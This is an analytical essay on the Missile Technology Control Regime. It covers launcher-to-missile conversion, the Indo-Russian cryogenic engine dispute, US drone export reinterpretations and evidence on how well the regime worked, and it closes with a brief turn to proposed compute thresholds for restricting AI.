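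A space rocket differs from a ballistic missile mainly at the end of the flight, because a satellite stays in orbit while a warhead has to come back down. In a chapter of Hayes's *Space Power Interests* (1996), Thomas Mahnken and Janne Nolan explain that engineers converting a launcher would replace the satellite with a warhead of roughly 500 to 1,000 kilograms inside a re-entry vehicle. A heat shield based on published designs would add only 34 to 45 kilograms. Most launchers already have guidance accurate enough to hit a city, which may require an accuracy of only about 10 kilometres, the same figure that the Pentagon's working group chose in 1983. Mahnken and Nolan conclude that any country able to build a launcher could turn it into a missile fairly quickly, although making a compact nuclear warhead would be much harder.

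A space rocket converted into a missile would have drawbacks. Brockmann and Raju point out that a launch crew can assemble and fuel a space rocket slowly, in good weather and without being attacked, while an army wants a mobile missile it can fire at short notice in poor conditions. Space rockets and missiles also need different speeds and a different balance between their stages. But a few converted rockets might satisfy a government that mainly wants to threaten an enemy's cities.

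Some newer launchers are closer to missiles in these respects too. Companies are developing small launchers that use solid-fuel boosters and may travel by road, so that customers can quickly replace a failed satellite. The industry calls rockets that can put up to 500 kilograms into orbit "micro launchers", and many of them are probably powerful enough for Category I.

Such companies now exist in many countries outside the regime. *Mapping the Spread of NewSpace Companies* (2024), a study by the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI, covered 49 of these countries. More than half had space companies working on missile-related technology, but only slightly more than a third had adopted some version of the Annex in their export controls.

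### Rockets that changed purpose

India provides the best evidence that the risk is real. In 1980 it launched its first satellite on one of its own rockets, the SLV-3, which was patterned on the American Scout. In 1989 it tested the Agni, a ballistic missile with a first stage derived from the SLV-3. A foreign company could have helped with the SLV-3 on an honest assurance of peaceful use and still have contributed to the Agni.

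Brazil did something similar on a smaller scale when it converted its Sonda sounding rockets into artillery rockets. Mahnken and Nolan believe Brazil wanted missiles largely to sell them. The United States barred exports to the launcher programmes of Brazil, India and South Africa on the grounds that the technology could help to build missiles.

France was less strict than the United States, and in 1989 it had been ready to supply Brazil with Viking engine technology. According to Mahnken and Nolan, France considered a missile nuclear-capable only if the buyer had an active nuclear weapons programme. The United States looked instead at how much the rocket could carry and how far, and the 1993 revision of the Guidelines supports that reading. Brazil gave up its missile projects in the early 1990s and joined the regime in 1995.

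### The cryogenic engines

The hardest test of the rule for space rockets was a Russian sale to India. In 1991 the Soviet space agency Glavkosmos agreed to provide two cryogenic rocket engines and the technology to make them, according to the Wisconsin Project's *Russia Transfer of Missiles, Missile Technology and Submarines Reported by the Press*. Cryogenic engines burn gases liquefied by extreme cold, in this case hydrogen and oxygen. The Indian Space Research Organisation (ISRO) wanted them for the upper stage of the GSLV, a rocket designed to lift communications satellites of up to 1,900 kilograms. The Christian Science Monitor's *Russians Up in Arms About Cancellation of Rocket Deal* gives the contract's estimated value as $350 million.

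The engine was badly suited to a weapon because liquid hydrogen boils away. A crew has to load it shortly before launch, so an army could not keep such a missile ready to fire. But the engine met the definition of a Category I subsystem. FlightGlobal gives its thrust as 76 kilonewtons. At that thrust, it would reach the threshold of 1.1 million newton-seconds in less than 15 seconds, and an upper-stage engine burns for several minutes. The GSLV itself was far above the threshold for a complete rocket.

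On 11 May 1992 the United States imposed sanctions on Glavkosmos and ISRO. For two years neither could receive American exports that needed a licence, sell to the United States or win US government contracts. The State Department's *US Sanctions Imposed on Russian, Indian Space Groups* (1992) said that all the regime's partners had judged the deal inconsistent with the Guidelines, and offered to consider a waiver if the two sides cancelled it. *Missile Technology Sale Draws US Sanctions* (Scherr, 1992) reports that Richard Boucher, the department's deputy spokesman, rejected the argument that the engines were for satellites: "There's no way to draw the line between peaceful and non-peaceful purposes." Governments therefore had to draw the line according to the technology. An American official later said he did not know whether any other partner would impose sanctions.

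Neither India nor Russia belonged to the regime, although Russia had agreed to follow its rules. The Christian Science Monitor's *Indo-Russian Space Deal Draws US Ire* quotes S. K. Singh, a former Indian foreign secretary, asking what right the Americans had to keep missiles for themselves. S. Chandrashekhar, who worked in ISRO's launcher office, had expected trouble. According to The Week's *The Indo-Soviet Cryogenic Engine Deal and MTCR* (2026), he said that the deal "clearly violated" the regime's provisions and that none of his colleagues would listen to him.

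Russia gave way in July 1993, freezing the transfer and promising to follow the regime's rules closely from November. *US, Russia Agree on MTCR Guidelines* (Scherr, 1993) describes the broad programme of space cooperation with the United States that Russia gained in return, including civilian satellite launches and work on a joint space station. Lynn Davis, who led the American negotiators, said India had received some information early on but no engines. She denied that Washington was compensating Russia for the lost contract.

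Yuri Koptev, who led the Russian space team in the talks, told a parliamentary hearing that good relations with the United States would bring in about $600 million and the Indian contract only $350 million, according to India Environment Portal's *Russia`s selfish volte face* (1993). He added that cancelling the contract would remove a possible competitor in the satellite-launching business. Many members of parliament were furious, and the opposition bloc Civic Union accused the government of trading the country's interests for American political support.

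India still got engines under a new agreement, in which Russia would supply seven flight-ready engines and two mock-ups for ground tests, but not the technology to make them. The Takshashila Institution's *India Russia Space Cooperation* says that India used the Russian engines on the first version of the GSLV. Meanwhile, ISRO sped up work on its own cryogenic engine.

This compromise does not follow from the Guidelines, which apply the same presumption of denial to a Category I engine and to the drawings for it. Davis nevertheless said the transfer of a few engines was not something for Washington "to have a strong view about". Distinguishing engines from drawings makes sense if the Americans mainly wanted to stop India from becoming self-sufficient. Koptev's remark about competition suggests a more self-interested motive on the Russian side. It does not show that Washington shared this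 motive, though American launch companies would have benefited in the same way.

### What the promise to space programmes is worth

The Guidelines promise not to impede space programmes, but the promise excludes anything that could contribute to the delivery of WMD. A Category I launcher could by definition deliver a warhead, so the promise does not cover it and does not conflict with the presumption against every Category I transfer.

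The promise does protect most other space activity, such as building satellites and ground stations. It also leaves a country free to buy a launch on somebody else's rocket, since the customer never receives the rocket itself. Brockmann and Raju find no general exception for space programmes in the regime's controls, only limited technical exceptions for particular items. A government that wants its own rocket therefore gets little from the promise unless it can build one without foreign help.

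Mahnken and Nolan suggested that an international agency launch such governments' satellites at attractive rates in return for a pledge not to build launchers themselves. This is the closest the missile field has come to the idea of reserving advanced AI for one international body. Governments never created the agency. Joan Johnson-Freese, in another chapter of Hayes's book, saw little basis for such institutions because countries had always treated rocket development as a national project. Mahnken and Nolan themselves list prestige and self-sufficiency among the reasons countries want launchers, and buying launches from a shared agency provides neither.

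### American launcher policy in 2026

Before 2025, the United States' strict export policy also covered space launchers. Washington would not encourage new launcher programmes even in other partner countries, according to CSIS's *(Still) Awaiting Launch* (2026). The policy did not always stop those programmes. In CSIS's *MTCR Reform* (2025), a panel discussion, the space specialist Kari Bingen complained that it had led South Korea to get help with its launcher from Russia. As a partner, Russia was supposed to apply the same presumption of denial.

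The US government now wants to sell launch technology to its allies. President Biden's January 2025 memorandum allowed more exceptions for selected countries, and *The National Space Transportation Policy* (2026), which President Trump signed on 20 August, goes further in promoting exports. It orders the State and Commerce departments to update their export policies and controls within 120 days (by 18 December 2026) and every two years after that. The updates should help American companies sell "space transportation-related capabilities to allies and partners", as long as this is consistent with non-proliferation and other national interests. The policy does not mention the MTCR by name, and it leaves the presumption of denial in place.

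How much will change depends on the new regulations. In an analysis for CSIS, Sean Wilson welcomes the policy but says that earlier high-level policy changes have barely reached the detailed rules companies must follow. The two departments published draft rules in 2024, and industry criticised the State Department's version for restricting technologies that foreign competitors already sold.

### How drones came under the same rule

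The Annex puts reusable drones in the same entry as cruise missiles because an operator who does not need a drone back can fly it into a target. But by the 2000s American companies were building large drones for quite different work. *U.S. Reinterprets MTCR Rules* (Kimball, 2020) lists General Atomics' Predator and Reaper and Northrop Grumman's Global Hawk as drones affected by the rule. Operators use all three to watch the ground for many hours at a time, and the Predator and Reaper can also fire missiles.

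A Reaper can carry well over a tonne of sensors and weapons and easily exceeds 300 kilometres under the regime's definition of range. The threshold covers only payload and range, so it makes no difference that the Reaper is a propeller-driven aircraft, slower than an airliner and fairly easy to shoot down.

The regime does not cover crewed aircraft, which looks odd because a fighter can carry a heavier load further and faster than a Reaper. Bingen points out that the United States trusts its closest allies with the F-35, its most advanced export fighter, but has hesitated to trust them with Reapers and Global Hawks. The regime's founders thought the trade in crewed aircraft was too large to control, but in 1987 the trade in large drones was still small enough to restrict.

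The evidence that buyers would turn drones into missiles is also weaker than for space rockets. Experts have warned about such conversions for at least 25 years, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-Proposed Missile Technology Control Regime Changes* (2025). But RAND Corporation studies in 2014 and 2018 played down the danger, and it is unclear whether any country has tried to convert a drone, whereas India used space-rocket technology in its Agni missile.

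The Congressional Research Service lists France, Germany, Italy and the United Kingdom as recipients of American Category I drones, and all four are partners in the regime. The United States turned down requests from Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates for drones that could carry large payloads.

### A proposal to measure speed

The United States first raised the problem with its partners in a paper for the 2017 plenary. In March 2018 it proposed adding speed as a third measurement. A drone above the Category I threshold would count as Category II if its top speed was below 800 kilometres per hour and the buyer gave assurances about how it would use the aircraft. Cruise missiles would stay in Category I at any speed.

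Ford (2020), *The New U.S. Policy on UAS Exports*, gives the fullest account of the proposal. Christopher Ford, the assistant secretary of state in charge of the negotiations, explains that 800 kilometres per hour is below the speed of known cruise missiles but above that of most drones used for surveillance and border patrol. Officials would have measured true airspeed with no wind, in the same standard atmosphere that the regime uses for range. They would have taken each aircraft's figure from the limits that aviation authorities use to certify aircraft, such as the "never-exceed speed".

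Speed is a reasonable way to tell a surveillance drone from a cruise missile, since a fast vehicle gives defenders less time to react and an airframe built for slow flight would need a major redesign to fly much faster. Speed works less well as a test for chemical and biological weapons, because a slow aircraft can still spray an agent over a city. The Congressional Research Service says it is unclear how the proposal would likely affect the spread of such weapons.

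American diplomats spent more than two years trying to persuade the other 34 partners, raising the subject at five meetings of technical experts and two plenaries. In response to objections, they lowered the proposed speed limit to 700 kilometres per hour, to leave a wider gap below cruise missiles, and excluded drones specially designed for stealth. The United States presented a revised proposal at the October 2019 plenary in Auckland, but the partners did not reach consensus.

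Ford blames a small number of governments. He says many partners supported the change, but a single country could block it, "such as, for instance, a bellicose geopolitical revisionist". Changes to the Annex need every partner's consent, which stops one government from weakening it but also lets one government block a correction. In a speech on the same day, *The New U.S. Policy on UAS Exports Under the MTCR* (Ford, 2020), he accuses at least one participant of reflexively opposing anything the United States proposed. He probably had Russia in mind, though he does not name it. He also does not report what the objectors said, so we cannot tell from his account whether they had better reasons.

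### Three American changes

The United States then acted alone. It has never proposed leaving the regime, and it describes each change as a way of applying the existing Guidelines.

| Date | Which drones | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| July 2020 | Selected Category I drones with a top speed below 800 km/h, excluding cruise missiles | Officials treat them as Category II and review each export case by case |
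| September 2025 | Military drones in general | The State Department reviews exports much as it reviews exports of crewed fighters |
| January 2026 | Civil drones that cannot carry 500 kg for 300 km | Exporters can send them to selected allies without an individual licence |

The July 2020 policy used the original speed limit of 800 kilometres per hour instead of the 700 that the United States had offered as a compromise. Officials continued to refuse exports of production facilities and the technology for developing or producing complete Category I drones. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Change to the License Review Policy for Unmanned Aerial Systems* (2021) applied the policy to civil drones the following January. The bureau expected only about twenty more licence applications a year, because American companies made few commercial drones of that size. The Biden administration kept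 the policy.

Supporters were disappointed with the results. In the CSIS discussion, Tom Karako called its implementation "glacial" and doubted that officials had ever applied it as intended.

On 15 September 2025 the State Department announced that it would review drone exports similarly to exports of crewed fighter aircraft. Officials assess fighter exports under the general American policy on arms sales, in which non-proliferation is one of several factors. Karako says the change covers all drones. If so, the speed limit no longer matters for military sales, and even the fast combat drones that Ford had promised to keep "effectively non-exportable" can now get an ordinary review.

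Reviewing drones in general as if they had pilots is also harder to reconcile with the Guidelines than the 2020 policy was, because the only aircraft the text exempts are "manned aircraft". A government can argue that a particular slow drone deserves an exception, but extending that treatment to drones in general comes close to rewriting the exemption.

In January 2026, by contrast, the Bureau of Industry and Security used an interim rule in the Federal Register to make some long-range cargo drones and agricultural spraying drones eligible for a licence exception. Companies can use the exception to export to selected allies if they notify the government and report their shipments, but it does not cover any drone that can carry 500 kilograms for 300 kilometres. An American company therefore still needs an individual licence to sell a large cargo drone to most allies, while the State Department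 treats military drones of the same size much as it treats fighter jets. Officials still use the old threshold because it gives them a ready-made limit on how far to relax the controls.

### Who gained from American restraint?

American officials mainly cited lost sales to justify the changes. Dent and Rumley (2025), in *How Washington’s Drone Policy Is Catching Up to Reality*, report that after repeated American refusals, many countries in the Middle East turned to other suppliers. Jordan, Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates, Egypt and Iraq have all bought Chinese drones, and some countries in the region have worked with China to make them. CSIS argues that the strict American policy also encouraged drone and missile industries in Turkey, South Korea and Israel. It adds that Chinese sales come without the conditions on use that the United States attaches to its own.

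Not all of these losses result from the Category I threshold. The list of China's customers doesn't show how many of the drones they bought were large enough to be in Category I. Turkey and South Korea are partners in the regime, and Israel follows its rules, so their companies succeeded under the same Guidelines as the Americans. CSIS's own example is the Bayraktar, the Turkish drone that Ukraine was flying when Russia invaded in February 2022. The model that became famous there, the TB2, carries only about 150 kilograms, so the presumption of denial would not have prevented an American company from selling something similar. Rachel Stohl of the Stimson Center, a think tank, said in 2020 that buyers increasingly wanted smaller drones, which the Category I restrictions did not cover.

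There is nevertheless demand for the larger drones. The United States approved the sale of eight MQ-9Bs, a version of the Reaper, to Qatar in March 2025, six months before it adopted the fighter-style review. Saudi Arabia has asked for more than 100 MQ-9s, according to Reuters reporting cited by the Arms Control Association, and these could be part of a $142 billion arms package. An American official said the new policy would make the United States the leading drone supplier "instead of ceding that space to Turkey and China".

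The regime was one obstacle to exports. Dent and Rumley say that American officials also worried about rivals capturing and studying their most advanced drones. The same worry has kept the United States from giving large drones to Ukraine. Dent and Rumley support the 2025 change but want strict non-proliferation conditions attached, and they note that the government had not explained which drones it would sell or to whom.

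### An outdated threshold or a weakened rule?

Ford mainly argues that the thresholds have not kept up with technology. In 1987 a drone that could carry 500 kilograms for 300 kilometres looked like a possible nuclear delivery system, but today many drones with that capability do not. He argues that when responsible suppliers refuse to sell harmless drones, less careful ones take the market, so the strict rule can harm non-proliferation as well as trade. He also thinks an institution that cannot adjust risks breaking down.

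Ford also argues that the United States was entitled to act alone, because a presumption is not a prohibition. Courts presume a defendant is innocent, but they convict when the evidence is strong enough. The comparison only partly supports him, because a court overcomes the presumption with evidence about one defendant, while the 2020 policy overcame it in advance for a whole class of aircraft. A standing policy for popular products also does not sound like one of the "rare occasions" that the Guidelines allow. Ford can reply that officials still review each sale and may refuse it.

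Critics were more concerned about what other governments would do next than about slow drones. The regime depends on voluntary restraint, and Kimball reports fears that other producers would reinterpret the rules for the products they wanted to sell. Stohl said the decision "allows others to ignore international restraints". Senator Bob Menendez instead objected that the decision would put deadly weapons in the hands of governments that abuse human rights.

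Cases in which another partner has cited the American drone policy to justify a missile sale are hard to find. But in the United States, the reasoning has already spread from drones to missiles. Van Diepen warned in February 2018 that if partners relaxed the rules for drones because armies used them in ordinary warfare, they could later do the same for ballistic and cruise missiles with conventional warheads. Seven years later, Karako welcomed the decision to treat drones like fighters but called it insufficient, and made almost exactly that argument for selling missiles to allies.

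## Did Category I slow the spread of missiles?

Category I probably delayed several missile programmes and helped to end a few. There is little evidence that it stopped any government that still wanted missiles and could get help from outside the regime. Both judgements are uncertain because nobody can observe how those programmes would have gone if suppliers had sold to them freely.

### What would count as success

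Export controls can work without ending a programme. Ozga lists effects that observers credit to the regime, including delays, higher costs, shortages of parts and conversion to other uses, as well as dismantled and cancelled programmes. A country may also finish its missile but find it less capable than it had hoped. In 2003 the Congressional Research Service reported that many analysts credited the regime with keeping many countries from advancing beyond Scud-based missiles.

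Any of this is hard to attribute to the regime because so much else changed at the same time. Spector lists nine diplomatic successes built around the regime's standards, five of them from 1990 to 1994. In those years the Soviet Union collapsed, a coalition defeated Iraq, the US Congress passed its missile sanctions law, and the regime grew from seven members to 25. Several governments also gave up their nuclear ambitions in the 1990s, which left them with less use for large missiles.

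Spector accepts that outside events helped in virtually every case. He argues that the regime still mattered because it gave diplomats an agreed standard to press for whenever those events created an opening. A paper for the Commission to Assess the Ballistic Missile Threat to the United States, a panel Congress set up in the 1990s, attributed the end of many programmes to internal political change and international pressure. Both accounts could be true, since governments applied some of that pressure through the regime.

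Observers also disagree about which cases count as successes. Spector includes China's 1992 decision not to send M-11 missiles to Pakistan. But Karp says in *Stemming the Spread of Missiles*, a largely favourable 2012 review, that China supplied them in 1992 and 1993.

The most useful evidence comes from individual programmes: where each one got its technology, and why its government gave it up.

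### Condor II

In the 1980s Argentina, Egypt and Iraq worked together on the Condor II, a ballistic missile with a planned range of about 1,000 kilometres. Supporters of the regime often cite the end of this project, which Spector dates to 1990.

The Condor II was vulnerable to export controls because the countries behind it depended on Western suppliers. *Looking Back* (Sidhu 2007), a sceptical review of the regime's first twenty years, includes Argentina and Iraq among the countries that had acquired missiles or missile technology mostly from the G7 and other Western nations. Ozga also credits the regime with encouraging Germany to tighten its enforcement laws. When the founding governments began to refuse licences and police their own companies, the project's sponsors had few other sources of equally good technology.

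The three governments nevertheless left for different reasons. According to Sidhu, Egypt left partly because it received about $2 billion a year in American aid, and partly because its "cold peace" with Israel led it to challenge Israel's weapons through diplomacy. Iraq left because it was starting its own ambitious missile programme, which took a war and years of UN inspections to dismantle. In Argentina, domestic political change and better relations with its neighbours mattered at least as much as the embargo.

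Of the three, only Argentina clearly gave up its missile ambitions. *Missile Nonproliferation and Missile Defense* (Sokolski 2002) reports that Egypt was still buying Scuds or Scud-derived missiles in 2002, this time from North Korea. Denied transfers probably help explain why nobody finished the Condor II, but they explain much less about what each government did next.

### South Africa and Brazil

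South Africa abandoned its Arniston ballistic missile and a closely linked satellite launcher in 1994, after giving up its nuclear weapons and joining the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Spector argues that renouncing such weapons makes it easier, at least in principle, for a government to give up the missiles that would have carried them.

The United States would support South Africa's membership of the regime only if it ended its satellite launcher programme as well as its missile programme. An official who had worked on the question for the US Defense Department explained why in a paper published by the Nonproliferation Policy Education Center (1993). A crew could reprogram a satellite launcher within hours to fly an offensive trajectory, so even if inspectors detected the change, no one would have time to stop it.

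The same official had commissioned an economic analysis from the RAND Corporation, which found that South Africa's forecasts of commercial success were nonsense because the launch market was too small. The programme was therefore likely to lose money even without an embargo. The United States had barred exports to the programme, which may have raised its costs, but Karp maintains that technical inability to sustain their programmes was not why South Africa and several other countries gave up their missiles. Category I seems to have mattered mostly as a condition of membership, since it defined exactly which systems South Africa had to give up.

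Brazil cancelled two families of missiles in the early 1990s, Avibras's SS series and Orbita's MB series. If Brazil wanted missiles largely to sell them, as Mahnken and Nolan believe, a shortage of customers could have ended the work as easily as a shortage of parts. Zaborsky (2003), in *The Brazilian Export Control System*, traces the country's export controls to its politics and economy in the 1990s, under President Fernando Henrique Cardoso.

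Karp reports that Brazil also got something in return, joining the regime in 1995 after it won access to American technical help for its space launchers. The effects of denial and diplomacy are hard to separate here, because the United States could offer this help as a reward only after withholding it for years. Some critics thought such deals weakened the regime, but Karp replies that almost every new member needed one and that the regime could not have grown without them.

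Taiwan and South Korea are weaker examples of success. Both gave up ballistic missile programmes, but Sidhu points out that each then developed sophisticated cruise missiles. South Korea also returned to long-range ballistic missiles after the United States relaxed its bilateral limits.

### Supply from outside the regime

In 1988, a year after the seven founding governments announced their policy, China sold Saudi Arabia several dozen DF-3 ballistic missiles. Wolfsthal gives the missile's range as 2,500 kilometres and NTI as 3,000, both at least eight times the Category I range threshold. China had not yet promised to follow the regime's rules, so it broke no commitment. According to NTI, the sale caused an international uproar that helped to strengthen the regime.

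NTI also calls this the only transfer of missiles with a range above 600 kilometres, apart from American sales to Britain. That is hard to reconcile with Karp's statement that North Korea supplied Iran and Pakistan with its Nodong missile, which can fly about 1,000 kilometres or more.

North Korea became the most important supplier outside the regime. Analysts long believed that it had obtained Scud technology through Egypt around 1980 and gradually developed larger missiles from it. In the mid-1990s, according to a chapter in *Fighting Proliferation* (1996), edited by Sokolski, North Korea was the only major missile exporter that had neither joined the regime nor declared support for it. It supplied a good part of the remaining market by itself, and by 2002 its customers included Pakistan, Iran, Syria and Egypt.

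Some of North Korea's own supplies may have come from a member of the regime. In October 2010 North Korea displayed the Musudan, a missile that seemed to derive from the R-27, a Soviet submarine-launched missile. Karp cites a later analysis that found North Korea had also relied on Russian missiles and technology for the Scuds and Nodongs it exported. Russia joined the regime in 1995, and Karp concludes that either its compliance was doubtful or its law enforcement was "comical". Any help before 1995 would not count against Russia as a member.

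Iran received missiles from North Korea and visits from Russian rocket experts, and it bought parts from Chinese companies. China promised to stop missile exports in 1992, 1994, 1998 and 2000, and in August 2002 it published a control list close to the regime's own. Yet Chinese-made graphite vanes, which steer a rocket by deflecting its exhaust, were reportedly still reaching Iran through North Korea as late as 2010. According to Spector, American officials usually blame such trade on weak enforcement rather than deliberate Chinese policy.

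Pikayev (2001), writing for the Carnegie Endowment, concluded from North Korea's and Iran's missile launches in 1998 that international controls were inadequate. By 2012, analysts disagreed about whether controls could still affect Iran. Karp thought that Iran still depended on imported technology. He cites Uzi Rubin, an Israeli missile expert, who believed that export controls could no longer stop Iranian industry and that imports now only sped up its work.

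Both countries have since supplied Russia. CSIS describes Iran's shipments to Yemen, together with North Korean and Iranian shipments to Russia, as the greatest ballistic missile transfers of the last decade. Some of the other weapons traded fall outside Category I. The Iranian Shahed-136, an attack drone that Russia has used heavily in Ukraine, carries a warhead of around 50 kilograms, a tenth of the payload threshold.

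Russia is still an MTCR partner, but buying these weapons does not break the regime's rules, which cover only exports. UN sanctions on North Korea are separate from the regime and much stricter.

### How buyers become sellers

In all these cases, the regime limited what its members sold, but buyers still wanted missiles. When most suppliers refuse to sell, the remaining ones can charge more. Wolfsthal observed in 1994 that China, as one of the few countries still exporting ballistic missiles, could demand "top dollar" or at least recover its design costs.

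A sale can then help the seller build a better missile, by bringing in test data as well as money. Sokolski thought it highly likely that North Korea's designers received data from test flights in Syria, Pakistan and Iran. A small exporter could therefore learn from many more tests than it carried out itself. The buyer also learns, first by maintaining the missiles and then by copying and improving them, until it can export its own.

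Sokolski concludes that enforcing the existing rules more strictly would mostly increase profits for companies outside the regime's control, including Russian companies, even though Russia had been a partner for seven years. If he is right, a group of suppliers cannot solve the problem by policing itself more carefully and must put pressure on the other sellers or their customers.

Refusal can also encourage a country to make its own missiles. Sidhu quotes an official Indian statement that justified the country's missile programme partly as a way to make major projects less vulnerable to embargoes. He argues that the regime may even have revived flagging domestic support for programmes in India, Iran, Israel, North Korea and Pakistan. Speeches and official statements are weak evidence of this, because a government that wants missiles for other reasons can still blame an embargo.

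Some buyers started with weapons that the regime hardly restricted. Speier lists India, China, Iran, Iraq and Serbia as countries that adapted the SA-2, a large Soviet air-defence missile, to attack ground targets. Iraq secretly planned to use SA-2 engines in missiles with ranges of up to 500 kilometres.

The regime's own members also leaked technology. Sidhu notes that Iraq's December 2002 declaration to the UN named nine American companies, seven British and one French as suppliers of missile technology. He treats this as evidence that members broke the rules. But he does not say how many of the sales came after the regime began in 1987, and Karp writes that Iraq was already acquiring European rocket technology before then.

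Suppliers outside the regime did not fully replace the ones that had withdrawn. Much of what they sold was based on decades-old Scud technology. Joshua Pollack, whose study Karp cites, found that North Korea's missile exports had fallen dramatically since the early 1990s, mainly because fewer countries wanted to buy. An outside supplier can defeat an embargo only if it makes what the buyer needs, and it needs enough buyers to stay in business.

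There are still many possible suppliers. In *Missile Proliferation*, Lewis (2021) counted nine countries outside the regime with some ability to produce ballistic or cruise missiles, although not all of them export.

### How researchers have judged the results

Most assessments rely on case histories. *Beyond the MTCR* (Mistry 2003) assessed the results of the regime and of a later code of conduct, under which governments promise restraint over ballistic missiles. It concluded that such measures may temporarily weaken a state's determination to build ballistic missiles but cannot prevent it from eventually building them. It proposed adding launch services for countries that want satellites, regional missile-free zones, a global ban on intermediate-range missiles, a ban on flight tests, and verification. Unlike export controls alone, most of these would bind or reward the countries that want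 missiles.

Quantitative studies are rare. Knox (2017), in *The State Of The Missile Technology Control Regime*, compiled data on every ballistic missile that countries possessed in May 2017 and traced how missiles had spread over time, globally and by region. He concluded that the regime had slowed the spread. His data can show that ballistic missiles spread more slowly after 1987, but a slowdown alone cannot distinguish the regime's effect from that of the end of the Cold War.

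| Assessment | Evidence | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Speier, 2004 | Experience as a negotiator, and the number of parts a missile needs | Some success, especially alongside diplomacy, sanctions and the interception of cargoes |
| Mistry, 2003 | The results of the regime and the code of conduct | Temporary restraint, but no prevention |
| Sidhu, 2007 | Governments' reasons for keeping or ending programmes | The embargo contributed to some decisions, but domestic and regional politics mattered at least as much |
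| Karp, 2012 | The number and type of programmes in the 1980s and in 2012 | Fewer programmes, and slower progress in those that survived |
| Knox, 2017 | Data on all countries' ballistic missiles | Slower spread |
| Spector, 2018 | Which countries have both powerful missiles and WMD | Remarkably few countries have both |

These writers agree more than their tone suggests. None claims that the regime can stop a determined government by itself, and even Sidhu accepts that it played some part in reducing the number of ballistic missile programmes. They disagree mainly about India, Iran, Israel, North Korea and Pakistan. Karp says that the surviving programmes slowed enough for neighbouring countries to adjust. Sidhu says that even the regime's strongest supporters admit it failed to significantly slow programmes in these five countries. Neither estimates the delay in years, so they disagree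 partly about how much delay counts as significant.

Spector's measure is more favourable to the regime because it counts a missile as a serious problem only if its owner also has weapons of mass destruction. As of 2018, he found ten such countries, the nine with nuclear weapons and Syria, which had chemical weapons. The measure fits the regime's stated purpose, but it also gives the regime some credit for nuclear and chemical disarmament, which other treaties and negotiations did more to bring about. The five countries Sidhu names, four of which have nuclear weapons, still count as failures on Spector's account.

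The regime may also look more effective than it was because its successes were the easiest cases. Governments that wanted Western trade and good relations with Washington were the most likely to give up missiles, and perhaps the most likely to do so even without the regime. Karp rejects the idea that the successes were easy, since each took concerted diplomatic effort, but he agrees that the regime was left with the most difficult countries.

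Cruise missiles offer a rough comparison. Karp reports that about a dozen countries were considering intercontinental ballistic missiles in the late 1980s, but that only four were candidates by 2012. Over a similar period, cruise missiles spread from three countries in 1987 to 23 in 2021, according to Alberque and Wright. Their count appears to leave out anti-ship missiles, since Argentina had already used French Exocets against British ships in 1982.

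The end of the Cold War affected demand for both ballistic and cruise missiles, so it cannot fully explain why ballistic missiles became less common and cruise missiles more common. Category I may account for part of the difference, because long-range ballistic missiles are usually large enough to meet the payload threshold, while many cruise missiles are too light. But Karp gives other reasons: cruise missiles became simpler to build, armies found new uses for them, and the regime's leading members used them in their own wars. The comparison suggests that Category I had some effect on large ballistic missiles but does not show how much.

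### The regime in 2025 and 2026

Russia was chairing the regime when it invaded Ukraine, another partner, in February 2022. The partners kept meeting. Switzerland took over the chair that October at a plenary in Montreux, where the partners agreed on a joint message for the regime's 35th anniversary. Brazil hosted the 35th plenary in Rio de Janeiro in October 2023.

It is unclear whether the partners have held a plenary since Rio. NTI lists none, but this is weak evidence because its latest entry of any kind dates from April 2024. A gap would not be new, since the partners held no plenary in 2010, 2018 or 2020.

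The regime was still working at a technical level in 2025. In December of that year, the Wassenaar Arrangement, a similar group for conventional weapons and goods with both civil and military uses, reported that its experts had kept up informal contacts with the MTCR about their control lists.

Russia has made those lists harder to change. Mark Bromley and Giovanna Maletta of SIPRI wrote in June 2026 that Russia had been vetoing new entries in the MTCR and two other export control groups. In its *Implementation Progress Report 2025*, the European Union's diplomatic service also complains of Russia's "obstructive tactics" in international bodies, though that complaint covers arms control in general.

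The veto has not stopped every change. The partners, including Russia, agreed to the small revision on maraging steel in 2024. A separate SIPRI review found that the export control groups still made incremental updates to their lists during 2025. The missile regime probably contributed little to these updates, since the EU was still working from the 2024 Annex in November 2025.

Items 1 and 2 stay in force whatever Russia vetoes, so the harm will grow mainly as new technologies appear that the list does not cover. A growing number of Wassenaar Arrangement members, and the EU, have partly solved the same problem by adopting national or European controls on items that Russia vetoed. MTCR partners could do the same, but companies in countries without such controls would still be free to sell those items.

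American support has weakened too. In March 2025 the US Commerce Department reportedly restricted staff travel to Wassenaar meetings and sharply reduced staff contacts with foreign governments. Bromley and Maletta describe the United States as the leading member of all four main export control groups "until recently". They note that proposals to replace these groups have attracted little support, and suggest reviewing China's old applications to join three of them, including the MTCR.

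Admitting China would address supply from outside the regime more directly than any change to the Annex. The United States blocked Chinese membership in 2004, partly because of China's missile sales to Pakistan and partly because it feared diluting the regime's standards. Karp regards this as a lost opportunity. But Russia's conduct since it joined suggests that membership alone does not restrain a supplier, and the consensus rule would give China a veto.

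### Delay or prevention?

The evidence that the regime delayed missile programmes is stronger than the evidence that it prevented them. Refusing to supply parts plausibly slows any programme that depends on them, and writers as different as Mistry, Ozga and Karp all conclude that the regime can delay programmes. But nobody has convincingly estimated how long the delay was, either for a particular country or on average.

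In the cases that look like prevention, the government also stopped wanting the missile, or wanted something else more. Argentina, Brazil and South Africa all changed politically while their programmes were unfinished. An embargo that delayed a programme by even a few years made it more likely that political change would come before the missile was complete, and that a new government would have less to give up. Delay may have helped prevent these countries from acquiring the missiles, although it could not have done so alone.

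Both Spector and Ozga credit the regime with slowing India's programmes, but India's demand for missiles lasted. By 2012 it was developing the Agni-5, with a range of about 5,000 kilometres, and when it joined the regime in 2016 the other partners did not require it to give up its missiles. North Korea had even less to gain from good relations with the partners. It went on to test a missile that could fly at least 8,000 kilometres, far enough to reach the western United States.

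Future delays are likely to be shorter. CSIS argues that the regime worked in its early years because the United States and its allies dominated the technology and could concentrate on a few buyers. Iran and North Korea now export missiles, and a country that Western suppliers turn away has more alternative suppliers than Argentina had in the 1980s.

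## Where have people proposed to draw a restricted line for AI?

Several writers want governments to restrict advanced AI more than they restricted missiles. The MTCR limits only exports, whereas a reserved category would limit development itself. One international body would be allowed to build AI systems above a set line, and everyone else, including companies in the countries that ran the body, would have to stay below it.

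Most proposals define the line by training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of treaty proposals, notes that writers disagree about which operations to count. Some count only those used in the initial training, while others add those used to improve the model later and to run it.

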